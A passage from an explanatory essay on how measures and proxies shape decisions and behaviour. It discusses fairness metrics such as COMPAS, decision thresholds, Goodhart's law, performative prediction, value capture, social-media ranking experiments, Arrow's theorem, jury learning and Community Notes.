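An earlier dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, had the same structure. Journalists led by Julia Angwin showed that the score wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed it, replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Jacobs and Wallach point out that both claims can be true, and regard the dispute as a disagreement about values that the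 two sides argued in statistical terms.

But the COMPAS label is also flawed, because it counts anyone the police arrest again within two years as a reoffender. That includes people who were falsely arrested and leaves out crimes that led to no arrest. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and equalising either measure would not correct that error. Amsterdam's 47% and 60% could have the same problem, because they depend on what investigators considered suspicious.

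Truong and colleagues offer a way to state each side's assumptions. Defining a fairness measure requires specifying the harm or benefit, the morally arbitrary factors that should make no difference, and the morally decisive factors that may justify different treatment. People who are alike in the decisive factors should face the same prospects, even if they differ in the arbitrary ones. In Amsterdam, the harm was a wrongful investigation and nationality was arbitrary. Someone who prefers the false positive rate treats the soundness of an application as decisive, because that measure compares innocent people only with each other. The city's measure compared whole groups without separating sound applications from unsound ones.

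Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* reports that Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied the question for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, concluded that fairness methods can measure a difference between groups but can't show whether it is justified. She also warns against simply forcing the numbers to match. An employer can select equal numbers of men and women for a job in countless ways, many of which have nothing to do with why anyone wanted equality.

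### The moral judgement in a threshold

Even a perfectly calibrated score, one where a score of 0.2 means a 20% chance, doesn't settle when to act. Suppose the model gives a probability p that Ben's music will keep someone awake next month. Let a be the cost of acting against a tenant who would have caused no trouble, and b the cost of leaving alone a tenant who does. If the office acts, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p)a. If it does nothing, the expected cost is pb. Acting is better when pb is larger than (1 − p)a, which means:

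p > a / (a + b)

This assumes that acting prevents the harm and causes no loss when the office is right. Suppose a missed case is a loss of 9. If an unnecessary friendly visit is a loss of 1, the office should visit when the probability is above 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If an undeserved fine is a loss of 3, the threshold for a fine is 3/(3 + 9), or 0.25. A tenant with a probability of 0.15 should get the visit but not the fine.

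The data can't supply a or b. Ben and his neighbour could agree on the probability and still want different thresholds, because a false alarm would harm him and a missed case would harm her. False alarms also harm some tenants more than others. A £200 fine hurts Ana more than Chi, but a single threshold treats it as equally harmful to both.

Anyone who sets a threshold implicitly judges how bad a wrongful investigation is compared with a missed error. Smart Check flagged applications with scores above 0.56. If those scores were true probabilities, the threshold would imply that a wrongful investigation is about 1.3 times as bad as a missed error (0.56 divided by 0.44). But more than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose that 7% of real applications deserved investigation, that the figure in training was 50%, and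 that the two sets of cases were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 would then mean a real probability of about 9%. Investigating at 9% implies the opposite judgement, that a missed error is about ten times as bad as a wrongful investigation, which is an odd view for a city that wanted to investigate fewer people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low in the pilot and that raising it would have been easy.

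Some organisations set thresholds by the number of places available instead of by costs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that programmes for high-risk patients have limited capacity, so they use the score to select those who would gain most. If a hospital doubles its places, it can lower the threshold so that patients it would have turned away last year now qualify, without anyone changing their view of how much those patients matter.

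### When the harm is rare

When the base rate is low, even a good test can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 100 of a school district's 10,000 pupils are at risk of harming themselves, and a monitoring system finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other pupils. It would flag 90 pupils who are at risk and 495 who are not.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
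| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or about 15%, concern a pupil at risk. The system classifies 95% of all pupils correctly, so a company could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy even though most of the alerts are false.

Whether 15% is good enough depends on what the school does next. By the thresholds in the housing example, it is high enough for a mild response (10%) but not for a harsher one (25%). Quiet talks with a counsellor could be worthwhile if they help 90 children, even if another 495 talks are unnecessary. Sending the police to 495 homes unnecessarily is much harder to defend.

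Schools in the United States already use such software. Gaggle, one vendor, scans what pupils write in their school accounts for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. In August 2025 the Associated Press reported that Gaggle had flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including more than 200 alerts set off by homework. The report also described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whom police arrested over an offensive joke in an online chat with classmates. Educators told the Associated Press that the technology had saved lives.

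About a third of the alerts in Lawrence concerned something real, a higher share than in the invented district. But "non-issue" was the officials' label, and they may have applied it to a pupil who had learned to laugh off a worrying message. The records also can't show how many pupils in danger the software missed. To estimate that, the district would have to look closely at a sample of pupils who set off no alerts, which would mean monitoring them more.

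### Harms that never enter the calculation

People often leave a harm out of both a and b because it is hard to measure or fix. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who test AI language systems for output that demeans or ignores social groups. Some of them gave low priority to measuring a harm if they couldn't already see how to reduce it. That is reasonable when time is short, but people are unlikely to develop a remedy for a harm that never appears in their results. Another participant described getting a number and then having to decide "when will this number become problematic?"

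System safety engineers, who help make aircraft and nuclear plants safe, have traditionally counted physical harm to people, property and the environment. *Risk of What* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding psychological harm for AI systems, defined broadly as emotional or mental suffering or distress, from passing frustration to serious mental illness. A system that annoys people could still be safe under this definition, because engineers consider a risk's likelihood and severity together before deciding whether it is acceptable.

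They show how this might work with a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool in safety engineering. An engineer puts an unwanted event, such as a chatbot abusing a user, in the middle. Causes go on the left, with measures to prevent the event, and consequences go on the right, with measures to limit the damage. Poor monitoring might be a cause and the user's distress a consequence. More testing before release could prevent the abuse, and a cap on how long people use the chatbot could limit its effects.

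Fearnley and colleagues would leave out systemic harms, such as discrimination or damage to democracy, which affect whole communities or institutions. They argue that these harms develop slowly, depend on politics and culture, and often can't be detected by testing a system's output. They also worry that including them would make "safety" mean the absence of anything bad. They would assign systemic harms to the wider field of ethical AI.

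The practical argument is convincing for harms such as the slow decline of trust in elections, but less so for discrimination. Fearnley and colleagues list racial bias in access to healthcare among the systemic harms, yet Obermeyer and colleagues measured that kind of bias and then reduced it. They found it by comparing almost 50,000 patient records, since no single record would have revealed it. An engineer could therefore exclude harms that nobody can yet estimate and still include some that appear only in groups.

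There is also some tension with Fearnley and Habli's argument, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, that "safety" has undergone the concept creep Haslam described in psychology. Counting passing frustration as a psychological harm would extend the word both to a new kind of harm and to milder cases, so the case for stopping at psychological harm needs more behind it than a dislike of expanding the word.

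Records of past incidents have a similar gap. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each incident on 13 kinds of harm, including psychological harm, which it added to an older list, and gives each kind five levels of severity. Rating incidents one at a time misses harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs. Amsterdam counted wrongful flags, each of which concerned one application. Marc van Hoof, a lawyer who has helped Dutch welfare recipients for decades, says "the government doesn't trust its people, and the people don't trust the government," a problem that no single application would show.

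## What steering by a measure does to conduct and values

Organisations usually check a measure against records from before anyone had a reason to care about it. Once they use the measure to decide who is fined or who gets a flat, people may change how they act, why they act and even what they want. Each of these changes can weaken the link between the measure and the aim it stands for.

### When people work to the measure

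In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control something. This became known as Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too strong, since speedometers still measure speed when drivers aim to stay below the limit. The problem arises mostly with proxies, which can change independently of the aim. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen.

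| Variant | What goes wrong | Example from the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing extreme scores also selects for luck | The flat with the most complaints probably had an unlucky month as well as loud tenants |
| Extremal | A link that holds for ordinary scores fails at extreme ones | Fairly low energy use suggests thrift, but very low use suggests a tenant who can't afford heating |
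| Causal | The measure goes along with the aim but doesn't produce it | Tenants who attend residents' meetings are quieter, so the office makes meetings compulsory, and the noise continues |
| Adversarial | People change the measure on purpose | Ben threatens neighbours who complain |

Only the adversarial variant requires anyone to cheat. Suppose luck, such as who is at home that month, accounts for half of the variation in monthly complaints between flats. A flat with 10 more complaints than average this month would have about 5 more than average next month, even if the office did nothing. If the office fines the flats with the most complaints each month, complaints will fall in most of them and the fines will seem to work.

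A measure can also fail so slowly that an evaluation would miss it. Schmer-Galunder retells the political scientist James Scott's account of eighteenth-century German forestry. Foresters planted timber trees at exact intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production and tax revenue rose, and the method became the world standard. But the new forests had lost the leaf litter and wildlife that kept the soil healthy, and were more vulnerable to storms and disease. The damage became visible only after several generations.

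99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's book of the same name, gives an example of deliberate gaming. New York began to judge its police precincts by arrests and closed cases, and at first the figures exposed corruption and bias. Officers then learned to discourage people from reporting crimes and to write speeding tickets, which open and close a case at once. Suppose a precinct solves 40 of 100 reported crimes. If officers talk 20 victims out of reporting hopeless cases, the closure rate rises from 40% to 50%. Twenty speeding tickets then raise it to 60%, although the police have solved no more crimes. Nguyen says he learned this story from *The Wire*, a television drama set in Baltimore, so it is better as an illustration of gaming than as evidence about New York.

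### When a prediction changes the outcome

Even if nobody games a measure, a prediction can change what it predicts. A bank that rates a borrower as risky may charge her more interest, which makes it harder for her to repay. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020. An ordinary model tries to keep its average error low on a fixed population of cases. In performative prediction, the population depends on the model:

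PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z ~ D(θ)

Here θ is the model's settings, Z is a case, ℓ is the size of the model's error on that case, and D(θ) is the population that results when an organisation uses the model. PR, the performative risk, is the average error after people have responded. Changing θ therefore affects the error by altering both the predictions and the cases.

Suppose a building would produce 10 noise complaints a month if no forecast were published. The housing office publishes a forecast, which makes neighbours listen out for noise, and every two complaints in the forecast lead to one extra complaint. A forecast of 10 produces 15 complaints. The office raises the forecast to 15 and gets 17.5 on average, then raises it to 17.5 and gets 18.75. The figures settle at 20, where the forecast and the outcome agree.

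Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped produce would leave it unchanged. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people respond weakly enough to its predictions and the error function meets certain mathematical conditions. If each predicted complaint led to more than one extra complaint, the forecast in this example would keep rising with each retraining.

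At 20 the forecast is exactly right, but the building has twice as many complaints as it would have had without a forecast. An office that judged its model only by accuracy would count this as a success. It could discover the problem by publishing forecasts for some buildings and not for others. The problem differs from that of learning from tenants who have already received help, because here the forecast itself changes what people do.

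### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can also change people's reasons for behaving well. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents arrived late, a teacher had to stay behind with their children. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centres then introduced a fine of about three dollars for parents who were more than ten minutes late, while the other four carried on as before.

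Late arrivals at the centres with fines nearly doubled over the next few weeks. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but lateness stayed high.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt a duty not to keep a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Or they may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the fine that the penalty was small. Both explanations fit the fact that lateness did not fall after the fine was removed, because parents could not easily forget what they had learned. Ben could learn the same thing from a £5 fine for loud music.

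Whether the rise in lateness is a failure may depend on the definition. If a parent would pay £20 for another half hour and a teacher would stay for £10, a higher charge that reached the teacher could leave both better off. An economist might say the centres set the price too low. But a teacher who wants to get home to her own children may care more about parents arriving on time than about the money.

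Later studies cast doubt on how often fines backfire. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) examines Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town that began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pickups fell from an average of about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had designed the fine with a working group that included parents, and it emphasised the burden on staff instead of the cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

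Deschamps and Pénin think these features preserved parents' sense of duty and may even have strengthened it. But the town introduced them together, so we can't tell from the figures which of them mattered. Parents might simply have feared a larger fine or losing their place. Lateness might also have fallen anyway, which a comparison of one year with the next can't rule out.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues turned the Israeli study into a survey in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, asking people to read about a day-care centre and predict how they would behave. People predicted less lateness when there was a fine, and the researchers did not find the shift in moral attitudes that the original explanation requires. People may be poor judges of what they would do, so this is weaker evidence than a record of how real parents behaved. Together, the three studies suggest that a small fine can replace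 a moral reason but doesn't always do so.

### When people adopt the measure as their own aim

Ben may turn his music down to avoid a fine and still love loud music. In other cases, people come to want a good score for its own sake. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes how this happens to someone whose values are rich, subtle or still developing. An institution or technology offers her a simplified version of them, often a number, and that version comes to dominate her decisions without her adapting it to her own life. Nguyen's opening example is a couple on holiday in Europe who turned down the opera because it would not add enough steps to the count on their Fitbit fitness trackers.

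A person who uses a number as a tool is still in control of it, so this is not value capture. For example, a woman might count her steps for three months, ask herself whether she feels healthier, and stop counting if she doesn't. Capture can be hard to notice because people may keep describing their values in the old way. A housing officer might sincerely say that he wants tenants to sleep well, but judge his own success only by the number of complaints. Similarly, a clerk in Meritown might start volunteering to get promoted and end up judging her own generosity by her points.

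Much of Nguyen's evidence comes from research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law schools. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools, they pursued different missions, and applicants had to think about which one suited them. The ranking formula did not count work such as supporting poor local communities. Schools that concentrated on such work fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, and most eventually gave up their missions.

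The schools may only have responded to incentives while their staff kept their old values. Nguyen sees a clearer case of capture in the students, most of whom seemed to assume that the highest-ranked school was the best one for them. But capture is difficult to establish here, because employers also read the rankings, which gives students who want jobs a good reason to follow them. His other example avoids some of this difficulty, because it involves a ranking that carried no concrete rewards. Governments still became very keen to rise in the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, though some may have wanted the prestige.

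Nguyen accepts that everyone gets values from others, but he argues that people need to adjust their values in the light of experience. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to master harder and harder climbs and was miserable. He began to enjoy himself when he aimed for elegant movement instead. Someone who adopts an institution's measure lets the institution decide what she values, and she can't adjust the measure to suit herself.

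Institutions have good reasons to prefer standard measures. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only someone with local knowledge could say how large it was. Acres ignore the soil, so a distant official could work with them much more easily. But a measure that works across a whole country will usually leave out the details that matter to one person.

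Nguyen accepts that clear measures help people do what they already want. Many people, for example, buy a Fitbit because they want to walk more and know they won't manage it without a count. He treats value capture as a trade-off that can be worthwhile. He also thinks some shared measures, such as those for carbon dioxide emissions, are worth having because people need to coordinate precisely. He proposes "value federalism", in which people pursue some values on a large scale and others on a small one.

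Standard measures are also useful because a person's tailored values may suit her better than they suit anyone else. A landlord who adjusts his standards until he enjoys his work might stop doing repairs. A rule that he must fix broken heating within two days protects Ana whether or not he finds it fulfilling. Nguyen's argument is most convincing for things like exercise and education, where the person who adopts the measure also lives with most of the results.

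Nguyen's book *The Score: How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game* (2026) compares institutions with games, since both give people goals. A player can adopt a game's score for an evening and then forget it, but an employee who ignores her targets may lose her job. Knowing that a measure can displace one's own values doesn't prevent it from happening. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, Nguyen says he entered philosophy because he loved strange questions, became obsessed with journal rankings, and found himself writing papers that bored him.

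### Changing what a feed favours

Social media provide some of the best evidence about the effects of an objective, because researchers can change what a feed favours and compare the results. Most platforms rank posts by engagement (how likely a user is to react to a post or linger on it), treating what people do as a guide to what they want. In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement for each post.

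In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption with 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the ten posts Twitter's algorithm would have put first and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the posts in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

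The algorithm's posts expressed more anger than the newest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Users were slightly more likely to say they wanted to see posts like the algorithm's, by 0.06, but for political posts they preferred the newest ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. People can therefore spend more time with a feed while disliking much of its political content.

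Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. They gave each post 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more like it, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed had less anger and hostility, but mainly because it removed posts from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents remained about as common as before.

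In this study the users defined "better" for themselves, and many were content to read insults about other people. An objector might instead measure how often readers see a fair statement of a view they reject. When the researchers broke ties between posts by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply and users did not get more posts from their own side. However, nobody used either version of the feed, and the researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement.

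The comparison with the newest posts may also understate the algorithm's influence. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm shows them, and they may write the kind of post it promotes. Over time, the list of newest posts would then reflect the algorithm too, which is an example of performative prediction.

### Moving hostile posts

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) proposed turning social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes directly into objectives for ranking social media feeds. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this approach to rank the X feeds of 1,256 American users during the 2024 election campaign.

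A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, distrust of other people and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as harmful if it had at least four of them. Participants saw their normal feeds for three days. For the next seven days, a browser extension moved harmful posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

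Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 points warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more ended up 2.48 points colder (−4.79 to −0.17). The effects are small and uncertain, but their opposite directions are good evidence of a causal link. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but not in a survey afterwards.

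Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on engagement, but a platform might still lose some. Participants shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and the study was too small to establish whether such a difference was due to chance.

The researchers defined "better" as warmer feelings between the parties, and drew their eight features from earlier work on threats to democracy. Someone who believes the other party threatens democracy might think warmth towards it is a mistake. She could also object to penalising a post for opposing bipartisanship, because campaigners for an unpopular cause often have to attack a compromise that both parties support. She might prefer to measure whether people's beliefs about the other party become more accurate.

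### A longer test on three platforms

In March 2026, Stray, Baker and colleagues published the results of a much larger experiment in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They compared five alternative ranking algorithms, or rankers, on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these rankers or to their normal feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. Expert judges chose three of the rankers in a competition, and the research team chose the other two.

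One ranker moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up. Another did the same and also moved insults and outrage down. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of each party, and a fourth favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties. The fifth added news from a politically varied list of reliable sources. The table shows their combined effect.

| Outcome | Average change compared with normal feeds |
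|---|---|
| Gap between warmth towards one's own party and the other party | 1.5 points smaller on a 100-point scale |
| Time on Facebook | 0.37 minutes a day less |
| Time on Reddit | 0.2 minutes a day less |
| Time on X | 0.32 minutes a day more |
| Users' reported experience of the platforms | Worse by 0.038 standard deviations |
| Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence | No significant change |

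The researchers estimate that a fall of 1.5 points would reverse about two and a half years of rising hostility between the parties. The change is still small, and it didn't come with more empathy or less support for violence. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarisation from showing posts in chronological order or showing fewer from like-minded sources. The new results suggest that the content of posts may matter more than their chronological order or the politics of their source.

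Whether the news ranker succeeded depends on the measure. Its designers wanted people to know more about the news, and it failed to achieve this. Of the five rankers, it reduced polarisation the most (0.044 standard deviations) but also worsened users' reported experience the most (0.068). The ranker that moved insults down reduced polarisation by almost as much (0.042) without a significant loss in user experience, so it is more likely to satisfy people with different aims.

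Stray and colleagues conclude from the extra time users spent on X that a platform can sometimes do better for society without losing business. But if users' experience also counts, the combined result isn't a Pareto improvement. The gap between the parties also shrank partly because people felt cooler towards their own side, which someone who values loyalty could see as a loss.

The researchers say they wanted to make political conflict more constructive rather than eliminate it, and they used existing survey measures to judge this. Google's Jigsaw unit helped fund the two rankers that relied on its software. The participants agreed to take part but did not choose the outcomes. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a different approach by Kolluri and colleagues, a tool that lets users re-rank their own feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom or usefulness. This gives each user control of the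 objective, but some might use it to avoid everyone they disagree with.

Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone, because people would write more constructive posts to gain attention. They could be right, but writers might instead learn which phrases the software scores as compassionate and add them to otherwise unchanged attacks, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

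### When a system changes what people want

These experiments can show that a feed changed people's attitudes, but showing that it made them better off is harder. Defenders of gentle steering, such as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, often say that a policy should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". That standard becomes unclear if the policy changes how people judge.

Suppose the housing office rewards quiet evenings for a year. Ben loses most of his musical life but comes to care a lot about his record of quiet evenings. The table shows how he would rate his old and new lives by his old values and by his new ones.

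| | Ben's old values | Ben's new values |
|---|---|---|
| Life before the rewards | 7 | 4 |
| Life after the rewards | 5 | 8 |

The office surveys Ben at the start, when he rates his old life 7, and a year later, when he rates his new life 8. It reports a gain of 1, but the two ratings use different standards. His new life is 2 points worse than his old one by his old values and 4 points better by his new values.

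Ben's approval at the end could mean that his life improved, or only that he now judges it by the standard the office taught him, so it can't by itself show that the system was effective. A control group would help establish whether the rewards changed his values, but not which values to use. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, one group came to feel warmer toward the opposing party and the other group colder. If asked, both groups might have said their feelings were reasonable.

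The office could ask Ben for approval beforehand, when the system hadn't yet affected his values. People sometimes choose to be changed, as when a smoker joins a programme to stop wanting cigarettes. But the philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people so deeply that they can't know in advance what the new life would be like for them. Asking beforehand also favours the values people already have. Jon Elster, a social theorist, pointed out in 1983 that people often stop wanting what they can't get. If Ana has given up hope of a warm flat, her low expectations are a poor standard for judging a heating programme.

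Even if Ben fully understood the reward scheme and agreed to it, he could still end up with values that suit him badly. Nguyen compares value capture to accepting the licence agreement on a new phone, which a person can accept or refuse as a whole but can't change.

Requiring approval both before and after a change would rule out some manipulation, but it would also rule out changes that people resist at first and are later glad of, such as a ban on smoking in restaurants. A system could also meet the requirement by moving in small steps. Ben might approve each month's slightly stricter target, both before and after, and end up with a life he would have refused if the office had offered it at the start.

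Another proposal is to ask what people would approve of if they had full information. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that a person's rational desires are those that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. On this view, Ben would have to understand both lives, and how the rewards had changed him, before choosing between them. This test handles simple ignorance well. If Ben approves of the scheme only because he wrongly thinks his neighbours asked for it, his approval shouldn't count for much.

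The test is harder to apply when the values themselves differ. David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody can fully grasp every life available to them, because what some lives are like depends on not knowing about the alternatives. Ben's new contentment might be like this if it would disappear as soon as he vividly remembered playing with his friends. Two equally well-informed versions of Ben could also disagree because one started with the old values and the other with the new. In practice, the office would have to guess what an informed Ben would say, and its guess would be another proxy. If the system chose which facts to show him, it could influence the result.

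The office could test whether Ben is merely going along with the scheme by stopping the rewards and seeing whether he asks for them back. But a lasting change isn't necessarily a good one. Parents in Haifa continued to arrive late after the fine was removed, which doesn't show that the fine had improved their values.

Results that don't depend on approval would give the office a partial check. It could record whether Ben sleeps better, owes less money or sees his friends less often, and might find that he praises the scheme while becoming lonely. But it would still have to decide how to weigh a night's sleep against an evening of music, and the old Ben and the new one would give different answers.

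## Using several definitions, and deciding who sets them

The housing office can't wait for Ben's old and new values to agree, and Ana, Chi and the neighbour never agreed with him. It could apply one definition of harm or good behaviour to everybody, or look for a way to use several.

### The case for one published definition

Suppose the office publishes a rule that a tenant pays a fine if neighbours from at least two flats complain about noise after 11 p.m. on three nights in one month. Ben may think the rule is silly, but he can work out what an evening of music might cost him before he starts playing. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that rules should be public, clear, fairly stable and enforced as written, because people can't follow a rule they have no way of knowing.

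A published rule also helps the office to treat tenants equally. An officer who relies on her own sense of harm may fine Ben and let off a tenant she likes. If she follows a written rule, an auditor can look up every flat that met its criteria and check whether she fined all the tenants. Ben can also appeal by showing that one of the complaints came at 10.30. If the office had told him only that his conduct was harmful on the whole, he would hardly know what evidence to bring.

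None of these benefits requires the definition to be correct, which is useful when people can't agree on a correct one. But applying a bad definition equally repeats the same mistake for everyone it misdescribes, as happened with the software that used medical costs to represent need. Publishing a threshold also lets people stay just below it. And the same people may lose every time. Ana works nights and sleeps during the day, so a rule about noise after 11 p.m. will never protect her sleep.

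### Putting the three policies to a vote

The office could instead ask the tenants. It would then need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's judgements into one decision. Suppose each tenant ranks the three policies by their own well-being score, shown in brackets. A Borda count gives a policy two points for each first place and one for each second place.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Chi | Borda points |
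|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and rewards | Third (3) | First (8) | First (13) | 4 |
| Warnings | Second (5) | Second (7) | Second (10) | 3 |
| Support for the worst-off | First (8) | Third (6) | Third (9) | 2 |

Fines win the Borda count, and they also win a majority vote because Ben and Chi prefer them to either alternative. Both methods leave Ana at 3, down from 4 now. The rankings show that she likes fines least, but not that fines would make her worse off than she is now.

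The office could protect Ana by excluding any policy that would leave someone below their present level. That rules out fines. Ben and Chi then outvote Ana to choose warnings over support, and everybody gains a point. However, this floor also protects people who are already doing well, so it would block a policy that raised Ana from 4 to 8 and lowered Chi from 9 to 8.5. A fixed floor of 4 for everyone would allow that policy and still exclude fines, so the tenants would have to agree on a baseline before they voted.

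In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has some fault of this general kind. His theorem applies when a finite group of two or more people rank at least three options. It concerns methods that turn any possible set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking for the group. No such method can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
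- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose Ana ranked the policies, from best to worst, as support, warnings, fines; Ben as fines, support, warnings; and Chi as warnings, fines, support. Support would then beat warnings, warnings would beat fines, and fines would beat support, each by two votes to one.

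The Borda count always gives a consistent ranking but breaks the second condition. Suppose Ana changes her ranking in the table because she comes to prefer warnings to support. Warnings now have four points and tie with fines, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether fines are better than warnings. Ana could produce the same tie by lying about her ranking.

Some votes are coherent despite Arrow's theorem. Majority voting works well for the tenants' actual rankings, partly because the policies run from harsh to generous and nobody puts the middle one last. The theorem also covers only rankings. An office can avoid the problem by adding up well-being scores or comparing the lowest ones, but it has to assume that it can compare Ana's scores with Chi's. The theorem doesn't justify leaving the decision to a designer either, because the designer would then be the single person whose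 preferences always decide. It also has nothing to do with whether the winning policy is fair, and the majority for fines harms Ana even though it is coherent.

### Keeping disagreement in the labels

AI developers take a majority vote whenever they give a training example the label that most raters chose. If six of ten raters call a message harmful, the developers label it "harmful" and discard the other four judgements. This takes little work and gives the model a clear target, but a group that makes up a tenth of the raters may be outvoted on every message where its view differs.

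Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the raters' individual judgements. The developers train a model to predict how each rater would judge a new message. They decide what kinds of people should sit on a jury, and in what proportions. The system then combines the predicted verdicts of such a jury. The housing office could require half of the jurors to be night workers for judgements about daytime noise. The office would have to write down whose opinions count and by how much. With a majority label, that depends on who happened to do the rating.

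The method needs many ratings from each person and personal details about them. It may also predict their ratings badly. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, compared a version of jury learning with their own model and several others on five sets of ratings. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on the largest set, in which 17,172 people had rated comments for toxicity. On a set about safety, the raters disagreed a lot, but their demographic traits explained little of the disagreement. A jury balanced by age and race could therefore look representative but miss the views that divide people.

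These tests measured how accurately a model imitates raters, and a model could do that well without making fairer decisions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, the organisers' report on a 2025 competition on learning from disagreement, concludes that researchers still need to think about how to evaluate such models and whether modelling individual raters is useful at all.

For chatbots, this work is part of pluralistic alignment, a field that aims to build AI systems that serve people with different values. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished several versions of this goal. If a user asks whether drumming at midnight is harmful, an "Overton" model presents the range of reasonable answers, and a "steerable" model answers from whichever viewpoint the user picks. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as the population would, so if 70% of people would answer yes, it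 answers yes 70% of the time. That may be acceptable for opinions, but an office that decided fines this way would fine about seven in ten tenants and let the others off for the same behaviour.

Steerable models can have personal settings that let each person choose her own definition. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, favour this approach for AI systems that try to help people live well. They worry that a system with a fixed idea of the good life would become paternalistic, and they want users and communities to choose its goals. Someone could ask for an assistant that follows every instruction, or one that reminds her of her long-term plans.

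Personal settings don't help with noise, because neighbours share it. Many people also never open a settings menu, so whoever writes the default still defines harm for them.

### Acting only where opponents agree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, has tested a different approach on a very large scale. Users write short notes that correct misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. Until 28 February 2022 a note appeared if a large enough share of raters found it helpful. Since then it has needed support from raters who usually disagree, a method known as bridging.

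Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the formula with which the system predicts how rater u will rate note n, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

r̂(u, n) = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a general level for all ratings and iᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be. The system uses only the ratings to place every rater and note on a line, at positions fᵤ and fₙ, so that people who judge notes alike are close together. The product fᵤ × fₙ is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's appeal to people regardless of their side and is the main test for publication.

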